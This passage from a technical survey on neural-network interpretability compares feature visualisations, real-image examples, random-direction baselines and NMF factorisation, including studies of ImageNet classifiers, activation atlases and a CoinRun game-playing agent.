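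Cardoso and colleagues also found that, among the replacements GCG tried, those with high estimates were not much more likely to help than those with lower ones, though they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations and didn't significantly improve people's ratings of the prompts. Prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, whether or not they were fluent. One possible reason for the contrast with images is that the text search is already constrained to real tokens and can't spread its changes over thousands of invisible adjustments.

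The three raters, one of whom was an author, saw each feature's explanation and strongest dataset examples next to the prompts. They therefore only had to judge whether a prompt matched a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two features together. For one feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, who is Iron Man. Some pairs had no such prompt, for instance when both features had to be active at the same token but each responded only to its own narrow set of words.

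## Whether a clear picture shows that a direction is meaningful

It takes two assumptions to conclude from a clear picture or a coherent set of top examples that the network uses a direction as a unit of its computation. The first is that the direction responds to the same thing across ordinary inputs, not only the few that activate it most. The second is that later layers use this response. Experiments have cast doubt on both.

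### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether neurons are easier to read than random directions. They looked for the images whose activations had the highest dot product with a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. The top images for single neurons also shared features, such as a straight diagonal stroke. The researchers found the same pattern in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

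They judged a few rows of images by eye and gave no scores. A random direction might also look meaningful because it happens to lie closer to one feature than to the others. Suppose that a layer of 256 neurons represents 1,000 features, with directions spread evenly through the space. A random direction's cosine similarity will be within 0.06 of zero for about two-thirds of the features, but about 0.2 for the closest one. If each image contains only a few features, the images with the most of that closest feature may rank highest and look consistent. Across the other images, the direction responds to a mixture of hundreds of features.

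A better test would therefore cover the whole dataset. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built such a test from images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each channel, they marked the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations and compared this region with the labelled region for each concept. They used the same overlap score as Collins and colleagues (shared area divided by combined area), with both areas totalled over the dataset. A channel counted as a detector for its best concept if the score was above 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach this score when they share about 8% of their area, but the small size of the marked region limits how high the score can be. If a concept covers 5% of all positions, even a channel whose marked positions all lie within it can't score above 0.1. Bau and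 colleagues report that other thresholds led to the same conclusions.

One experiment applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts detected by at least one channel fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

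The count behind the 80% figure depends on how many different concepts the channels detect, so it would fall if many of the rotated channels detected the same few concepts, even if each channel was easy to read. The automatic labels are also imperfect. Among channels in the last layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

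Still, the whole-dataset score can explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found rotated directions whose top images looked highly consistent but whose scores over the dataset were low. *Feature Visualization* falls between the two studies, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This was a judgement from experience, and the random directions shown in the paper were hand-picked.

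The advantage of neurons also depends on the network. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, although that network was slightly more accurate. They suspect that this rescaling makes the axes easier to rotate during training.

### A baseline for factors

A factorisation selects a subspace and particular directions within it. If most directions in that subspace look meaningful, a factor that looks meaningful is no evidence that the method selected good directions. To provide that evidence, the factors have to look more meaningful than random directions from the same subspace.

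The made-up layer shows how misleading top examples can be. If we pick random directions in the plane of f1 and f2 and look only at the input with the highest dot product, about 44% of the directions look like clean detectors for f1 or f2, because their top input contains a single feature. Almost all of these directions are mixtures. The true direction of f1 does not look like a clean detector, because its top input contains both features.

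A fair comparison would rotate the factors at random within their subspace, choose images for the old and new directions by the same rule, and show the images to raters who don't know which directions they came from. With PCA, the rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so any difference in readability must come from the choice of directions. With NMF, a rotation would usually create negative entries, so random non-negative mixtures of the factors would make a fairer comparison.

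This baseline matters most when the table comes from similar inputs. If every row comes from a picture of a train, the top images for almost any direction will show trains. Random directions from the whole activation space are easier to beat, because they also include directions in which the activations hardly vary. The ICA audit used neither baseline.

### Optimised pictures and photographs

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels from the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants chose which of two photographs strongly activated a channel, with the help of either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or other photographs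 from ImageNet. The two candidate photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

| Experiment and reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First (10 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
| Second (23 people): nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second (23 people): one strongly activating | 65% | 73% |

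Without reference images, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The optimised images helped, but the photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other participants. Using channels known for their clear pictures instead of random channels made no significant difference.

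One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when people are judging other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are mainly meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. They add that supporters of optimised images often see the images' independence from natural images as a strength, because it should isolate a feature more precisely. If it did, the optimised images should also have helped people judge photographs.

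The result also holds in other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and they did no better on larger models or models trained on more data. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every model tested with both, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, even though its optimised images helped much more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

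They also made the task slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit very strongly, since only about 12,000 images in a collection of 1.2 million would activate it more. Yet accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images.

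The harder test would be unfair if the most extreme images formed a separate group with a different cause. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak among the highest values. That makes a separate group less likely, but a unit could still respond to different things at different strengths. In either case, a picture that explains a unit's strongest responses may not explain its weaker ones well.

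### Causes and correlates

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it, such as the grass around birds when a unit detects beaks. *Feature Visualization* also cites the flexibility of optimisation as an advantage, since researchers can ask, for instance, how an image would have to change for a second neuron to become active.

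Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people gain this causal knowledge. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, with a square patch covering a different part of each copy. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

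The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and 18 units. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and about 67% with optimised images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot all gave almost the same accuracy as optimised images. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered, which requires no knowledge of the unit, would have given 63%.

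These results are evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, but they don't show that the images lack causal information. A patch of fixed size may cover several features at once, so the test can't measure fine distinctions such as eyes versus the fur around them. The images may also contain information that people fail to use.

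Newer methods could do better. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that MACO's pictures helped people with this kind of task. But no group saw photographs as references, so the study doesn't show whether MACO's pictures now help as much as photographs do.

### Neurons and NMF directions

Photographs can also show whether one set of directions is easier to interpret than another. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare neurons with NMF factors found by CRAFT. The latest version, from 2026, covers three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. Two used ResNet50 and the third used VGG16, with 80 neurons from each network.

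Each participant was tested on either neurons or factors, not both. In each of 40 trials, nine images that strongly activated a direction appeared on one side and nine contrasting images on the other. Participants chose which of two new images shared the pattern of the first group. For neurons, the researchers drew the nine strongly activating images at random from the top 150, which covers a wider range of activations than the top nine would.

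The factors were consistently easier to recognise than the neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. In earlier versions of the task, the general subject of the images could give away the answer, so Colin and colleagues added a control for this.

The two networks also compared differently depending on the directions used. To measure how close a factor d is to a single neuron in a layer of p neurons, the researchers used

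(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the ordinary length. The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for a factor spread evenly over all neurons. In the made-up layer, f1 = (2, 1, 0) scores 0.53. The factors in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons than those in VGG16. A comparison of neurons hid the difference in readability between the networks, while a comparison of factors showed that ResNet50 was the more readable of the two.

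This limits what we can conclude from the study of nine models, which tested only individual units. Larger models may have features that are at least as readable but less closely aligned with neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes features align with neurons.

Together, the experiments suggest that NMF factors are easier to read than neurons, and neurons easier than random directions, but the experiments used different networks and measures. Colin and colleagues compared only neurons and factors, so we don't know how random mixtures of the factors would have scored. Part of the factors' advantage may come from the subspace they span rather than from their particular directions within it.

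### When pictures and behaviour come apart

The human studies measure how much a picture helps on average. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked how badly a picture can mislead. They altered image classifiers so that the visualisations were unrelated to what the units normally respond to. In one network, they made a unit's visualisation show a painting of their choice. In another, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical, although the units still did different things. Accuracy on photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7% in one network and did not fall in the other.

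Visualisations are therefore unreliable evidence about a network when they come from someone with a reason to hide its behaviour, such as a company facing an audit. The manipulation doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same problem, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of it in an unaltered InceptionV1. For each ImageNet class, they optimised images to activate the output unit and compared the activations these images caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 on average and photographs of different classes would score 0.

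Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. An optimised image of a crocodile was about as similar to a photograph of a crocodile as a photograph of a flower or a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that the network processes optimised images and photographs along largely different paths.

That conclusion is a problem for using optimised images to trace how a network recognises a crocodile step by step, but it is weaker evidence that the picture misrepresents the output unit. Optimised images have unusual edges, colours and textures, which early layers respond to, so we would expect large differences in those layers even if the images did contain crocodile features. Pictures that produce more natural activations, as MACO's and VITAL's are meant to, might also score higher on this test.

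### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even if the optimisation works perfectly. Let f be a unit's activation as a function of the image. An ideal visualisation provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The limit is on how well anyone could then predict f(x) for another image x.

Someone who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem proves that no strategy guarantees a smaller error, even for someone who knows that f is a trained neural network. For any f and any strategy, there is another function of the same kind with the same visualisation, and the strategy is wrong about that function by at least half the range on some image.

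Two units can have identical visualisations but respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose the input is a single pixel x between 0 and 1. One unit's activation stays close to 0 until x is nearly 1, then rises steeply to 1. Another unit's activation jumps almost to 1 as soon as x rises above 0, then increases slowly to 1. Both activations are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so the visualisations are identical. At x = 0.5, however, one activation is almost 0 and the other almost 1. Any prediction of the activation there from the visualisation alone must be wrong by nearly half the range for at least one of the units.

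A second theorem covers an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The visualisation can't guarantee a correct answer here either, even if f is known to be convex or to rise steadily with every pixel. A guarantee requires very strong assumptions, such as that f is constant, is a linear function of a single input, or changes slowly enough across all images.

Both theorems concern the worst case, so they don't contradict the results of Borowski and colleagues. Their participants answered a question much like the easier one and were right 82% of the time with optimised images. Real units may be far more regular than the functions in the proof, and the photographs people judge are a tiny part of all possible images. The argument would apply equally to a researcher who looked only at the most and least activating photographs. One reason to include photographs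 with medium activations is that they provide further points on the function.

If simpler functions are easier to predict, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed direction at the start of the optimisation and compared this with scores for how well people understood the same units. Units with straighter paths had higher scores (the rank correlation between change in direction and score was −0.36). Over the full 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. They call these results very preliminary evidence. They say their results don't make feature visualisation a "dead end", and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable.

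### Responding to a pattern and using it

Even a perfect description of what activates a unit does not show what the network does with the activation. The clearest examples are channels that are never active on natural images. In ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels (0.69% of the total) that had zero activation on every image in the ImageNet training set. Visualisations of these channels contained patterns much like those of other channels, and people could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Even when their visualisations are clear, these channels play no part in classifying the training images.

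Active units can also be misleading, because their role depends on where their output goes. Geirhos and colleagues recall a 1988 study by Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski of a small network that computed the shape of shaded surfaces. Some of its units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a surface was convex or concave. The same problem affects *Network Dissection*, which also labels units by what activates them.

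Researchers have to intervene on a direction, as they do in steering, to find out whether a network uses it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) first matches units to concepts and then manipulates them. In a network that generates images of scenes, this showed which objects the network can generate in which surroundings. Colin and colleagues estimated importance with less computation, by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the class score. That estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation.

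How easy a unit is to understand may not predict how much it matters to the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treats as an open question which properties of a unit predict its contribution to accuracy. Borowski and colleagues mention a 2018 suggestion by Ari Morcos and colleagues that easily understood units may even matter less than others. If so, researchers who study only the directions with clear pictures could miss much of what determines the network's answers.

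## Factorising first and visualising the factors afterwards

Researchers often factorise a network's activations first and then visualise the factors. Factorisation reduces hundreds of channels to a few directions, and an optimised image or a set of real examples then shows what each direction responds to.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses pictures instead of written labels because words lose detail. The image classifier it studies, GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), has several floppy ear detectors that seem to respond to different ear lengths and degrees of droopiness. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

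### Neuron groups in one image

The article calls its factors neuron groups. A notebook for Lucid, a software library for visualising networks, finds them in a picture of a dog and a cat:

1. Run GoogLeNet on the picture and record the activations of a middle layer.
2. Apply NMF with k = 6, which gives six groups.
3. Put each factor's coefficients back on the image grid, which gives a heat map for each group.
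4. Optimise a small image for each factor.
5. Estimate how much each group contributed to the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

The last step uses the gradient gᵢ, the rate at which the class score changes with each channel at position i:

effect of group j ≈ Σᵢ uᵢⱼ (vⱼ · gᵢ)

The notebook numbers the groups from left to right by where in the picture they are strongest:

| Class | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
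|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 support the Labrador, and groups 5 and 6 support the cat. Group 4 raises both scores by about the same amount, so we need its heat map and picture to guess what it represents. The estimates treat the rest of the network as linear, which is only roughly true this far from the output.

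The groups describe a single image, and the article advises against using them on another. One reason is that the second image may contain things that the first did not. Another is that a group may combine features that occur separately in the second image. In the made-up layer, f1 = (2, 1, 0) and f2 = (0, 1, 2). If f1 and f2 always occur together in the first image, a single factor, (2, 2, 2), reproduces all its activations. If f1 occurs alone in the second image, the closest match is half of this factor, (1, 1, 1). The heat map would show half a group at a position that contains all of f1 and none of f2.

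Computing new groups for every image solves this problem, but group 3 in one image is then unrelated to group 3 in the next. Methods that factorise activations from many images together, such as CRAFT, lose some detail about each image, but we can compare their factors across images.

The article also proposes a way to make the groups in neighbouring layers fit together. The method splits each activation in the earlier layer into one entry for each group in the later layer, in proportion to the size of its attribution to that group, and then factorises this larger table. The proposal is tentative, partly because the method tends to create separate factors when the same channel contributes to different groups in different places.

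### Activations, gradients or attributions

The matrix to factorise can contain gradients or attributions instead of activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factorising activations to find what the network detected, gradients to find what would change its output, and attributions to find what caused its current output.

The difference is easy to see in the made-up layer. Suppose that a class score is the sum of neurons 1 and 2 and ignores neuron 3. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the attributions:

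| Input contains | Activations | Gradient | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| f2 alone | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| both | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| neither | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The gradient is the same for every input, so factorising the gradients gives only one factor, (1, 1, 0), which can't distinguish f1 from f2. The attributions separate the two features but drop neuron 3, which has no effect on the score. Factors from attributions therefore leave out much of what a layer detects but doesn't use for that output. Errors in the attribution method also carry over to the factors, and the article warns that many such methods may be unreliable.

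### Activation atlases

Neuron groups split one image into parts, whereas *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows whole activation vectors from many images on one map.

"Activation Atlas" ran GoogLeNet on one million random ImageNet training images and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. It used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other, to arrange the vectors in two dimensions. It then laid a grid over the result, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimised an image for each average.

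In one middle layer, animal heads fill the top left of the map. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. In another region, fruit become smaller and more numerous along one path. Sand and water are in separate places in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar". By the last layer before the output, some cells show them together.

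The atlas also helped the researchers find testable mistakes in the network. When they compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", one shark cell looked partly like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark".

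The researchers tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about 40% of cases, or about 50% when the researchers picked the best corner of the image for each patch. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the designed patch did more than cover up evidence for the correct class. Because the researchers changed the input and observed the output, these tests are much better evidence than the pictures alone. But they chose the patches from comparisons that looked promising, and not every picture in the atlas led to a patch that worked.

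Averaging can create misleading pictures. If a cell contains equal numbers of inputs with f1 alone and f2 alone, their average is (1, 1, 1), which points in the same direction as (2, 2, 2), the activations for an input with both features. The picture would so show f1 and f2 together, although no input in the cell contains both. UMAP makes such mixtures less likely by keeping different activations apart, but the result depends on its settings and on the size of the grid cells.

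An atlas can only show activations that occur in the sample. The researchers found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but a larger sample from the same dataset wouldn't include kinds of image the dataset lacks. An atlas also doesn't show how a few directions combine to make many activations, which is the main thing a factorisation provides. The researchers suspect that matrix factorisation could help with this, but don't know how. They tried k-means instead of the grid and found its pictures harder to interpret, though this was a subjective judgement.

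### Two ways to show the same factor

Later work on image classifiers often shows both optimised images and real crops for each factor. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues optimised images for NMF factors from classes such as chainsaw, golf and English springer. They compared these images with the crops that had the highest coefficients and judged that both showed the same concepts. Fel and colleagues also used MACO to make images of CRAFT's factors for every ImageNet class for a public website, where users can click an image to see the matching crops.

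They argue that showing a factor as both an optimised image and a set of image crops reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. For example, if the optimised image seems to show a beak but the crops show yellow flowers, a user has reason to doubt the beak interpretation. Agreement between the two views is weaker evidence, because both show only what activates the factor most.

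VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, needs an extra step to visualise factors. Görgün and colleagues find the position in each reference image where the activations have the highest cosine similarity with the factor, then trace relevance back from that position, using the factor's entries as the starting weights. The resulting relevance scores determine which parts of the reference images the method imitates.

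*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) visualises factors with image crops instead of optimised images. For each of six NMF factors, it searches the activations of 50,000 images for the most similar positions and shows the eight best crops. The crops are 32 pixels wide for one layer and 74 for a later layer, because a position in a later layer depends on more of the image.

### An agent that plays CoinRun

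In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a network for which optimised images failed completely. The network played CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and other hazards to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the network can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

At each step, the network sees one image of 64 × 64 pixels. Two small squares in the image's top left corner show the agent's speed. The network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a value function, which estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for time. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

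Optimised images were featureless clouds of colour for every layer except the first. Hilton and colleagues changed the size of the random shifts, penalised extreme colours, tried a different objective, and optimised images for NMF factors instead of single channels. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

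Real examples worked much better than optimisation. The researchers took a few thousand images from the agent's games and applied NMF to activations from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They then cut out the patches where each of 16 factors was strongest. One factor's patches showed coins, another's buzzsaws, and a third's the agent or enemies moving right. Several others showed walls or the ends of platforms. The factors were therefore at least partly readable, even though optimisation could not produce a readable picture of them.

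Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. CoinRun has only a few kinds of graphics, so these shortcuts work during play. But an optimiser can search all possible images, and the same shortcuts may respond to some that look nothing like a coin. Photographs are far more varied than CoinRun's graphics, which may be why optimised images work better for ImageNet classifiers.

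The strongest patches overall for the coin factor showed only coins. When the researchers looked for the strongest example at each position separately, they found that the factor also responded to a white speed square in the top left corner, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed. Checking each position separately is useful whenever the same channel may have different roles in different parts of the screen.

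### Factors from attributions

Hilton and colleagues got clearer factors by applying NMF to attributions for the value function. They calculated the attributions with integrated gradients, which multiplies each activation by its average gradient as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values.

Averaging the gradient matters when a response levels off. Suppose an output equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so multiplying the activation by the gradient would give an attribution of zero. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and zero for the rest, so its average is ⅓, and 3 × ⅓ gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output when all activations are zero.

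Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before applying NMF. With only four factors, they found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four factors from activations were less relevant to the game.

In both cases, the factors were nearly one-hot, with almost all of each factor's weight on a single channel. NMF had mostly picked out important channels rather than discovering new combinations of them. The study is therefore good evidence that factorisation can find the relevant parts of a layer, but weak evidence that factors are easier to interpret than neurons.

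The researchers overlaid the factors' attributions on recordings of the game, using a different colour for each factor. In one frame, the value function rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

The colours could also be hard to interpret. The buzzsaw factor sometimes had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the next. Hilton and colleagues think this happens when two things usually occur together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value in ordinary levels but very different attributions.

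### Editing the network

To test the labels, the researchers tried to make the agent blind to one factor at a time. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the part of the activations that lies along the factor v:

a → a − v (v · a) / ‖v‖²

In the made-up layer, removing f1 turns (2, 1, 0) into zero, as intended, but it also turns f2 into (−0.4, 0.8, 2) because the two overlap at neuron 2. CoinRun's factors hardly overlap because they lie almost entirely on different channels, so removing one should leave the others nearly intact.

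Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels it failed because of each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw factor | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy factor | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

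Removing the buzzsaw factor made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and barely changed other kinds of failure. Removing the factor for enemies moving left increased collisions with those enemies the most. It also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction, so this isn't clearly a side effect.

The edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers hid the buzzsaws from the original agent (last row), it failed because of them 32.20% of the time, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50%, but further repetitions damaged the agent's other abilities. The factor is therefore part of how the agent avoids buzzsaws, but the network must have other ways of detecting them, so a complete account would need more than one factor.

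### The diversity hypothesis

All of these results came from the layer where the factors were easiest to read. Its factors mostly detect objects, whose positions CoinRun randomises. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features become readable when the training data vary in the kind of thing the features detect. For example, readable object detectors should usually appear if and only if the arrangement of objects varies enough. Without diversity, a network can memorise its training data instead of learning general features.

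They tested this by training two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight factors from each network, without being told how many levels it had seen. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Factors judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
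| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Networks that performed better on new levels also had more readable factors, but the judgements of readability were very noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the factors readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also guess the number of levels from the value function, which rises more smoothly when a network has memorised its levels. They stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated the trend. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

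The failure of optimised images further complicates the role of diversity. CoinRun has few kinds of graphics, so its pixel-level diversity is low, yet the object factors could be interpreted from real examples. Randomly generated graphics should have improved the optimised images but did not. The researchers suggest that the kind of diversity that matters may depend on what the task requires.

### The coin and the end of the level

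An agent can have a factor that detects coins and raises the value function without trying to reach the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Two of the researchers, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), report in a post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, that the network Hilton and colleagues had analysed did the same.

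An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents much less likely to miss it. Generating 100,000 different levels had not solved the problem, because the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied.

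They also examined their own agent's value function. Across 950 images, it was much higher near the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. The agent's policy did not match its value function. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the value function was highest just before the wall. Factors from value-function attributions may therefore do little to explain why the agent moves as it does.

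jbkjr and Langosco applied the factor analysis to games with the coin in random places. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution, and no single factor detected it in every context. Several factors had patches with coins in them, often alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground.

Hilton agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level but raised four problems with this factor analysis. First, the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed squares, so more than the coin's position had changed. Second, the analysis used the new levels both to find the factors and to measure their attribution. The old coin factor might still have had some effect but have been too weak for NMF to select. It would be better to find the factors in ordinary levels and then measure them in the new ones.

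The third problem is that low attribution has two possible causes. The coin factor may be less active when the coin is away from the wall, or equally active but less important to the value function. Measuring its coefficients would distinguish the two. Finally, the patches show only the strongest examples. A factor with a small weight on coins may have coins in most of its patches, even if it usually responds to something else. Hilton gave the example of a factor from the original study whose patches all contained buzzsaws, although it was often active on platforms without buzzsaws.

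The coin factor can therefore detect coins even if the coin is not the agent's goal. Its positive attribution in ordinary levels is also ambiguous, because the coin and the wall always appeared together. The editing tests covered buzzsaws and enemies but not coins. Removing the coin factor and checking whether the agent still ran to the end would have tested the goal more directly than any visualisation of the factor.

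### Comparing networks with people

The same combination of methods can show how a network's factors differ from people's. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. To get comparable judgements from VGG-16, an image classifier, they took the dot product of its activations for each pair of the three images and counted the image outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out.

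They then learned two separate sets of coefficients, one from people's answers and one from the network's. Each object i has a vector yᵢ of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero. The probability that i and j form the pair when k is the third object is

exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ)]

For example, if the first dot product is 2 and the others are 0, this probability is 79%. The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

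This gives coefficients for each image but no directions in the network, so the researchers used linear regression to predict each dimension from the activations. The regression gave each dimension a read direction, and its predictions explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension. This let them use StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates realistic pictures, to search for images. They started from the best of 100,000 random images and rewarded a high value on the chosen dimension and low values on the others.

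The resulting images fitted the labels that people had given the dimensions, as did heat maps and tests in which the researchers changed an object's colour, shape or background. But comparing the network's dimensions directly with the human ones revealed differences that the images hadn't shown. The network's animal dimension was very low for some images of animals and high for some cages and mesh. Its string dimension included objects that were nothing like string. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had a correlation of up to 0.80, which left room for such exceptions. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were more often visual or mixed.

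A newer method makes this kind of analysis easier to apply to other data. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, start from a table S of similarities between inputs and look for

S ≈ WWᵀ with W ≥ 0

To choose the number of dimensions, they hide some of the similarities and pick the number that best predicts the hidden ones. In simulations, this was more accurate than parallel analysis. They applied the method to human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Across the datasets, the dimensions reappeared reliably in 30 runs from different random starts.

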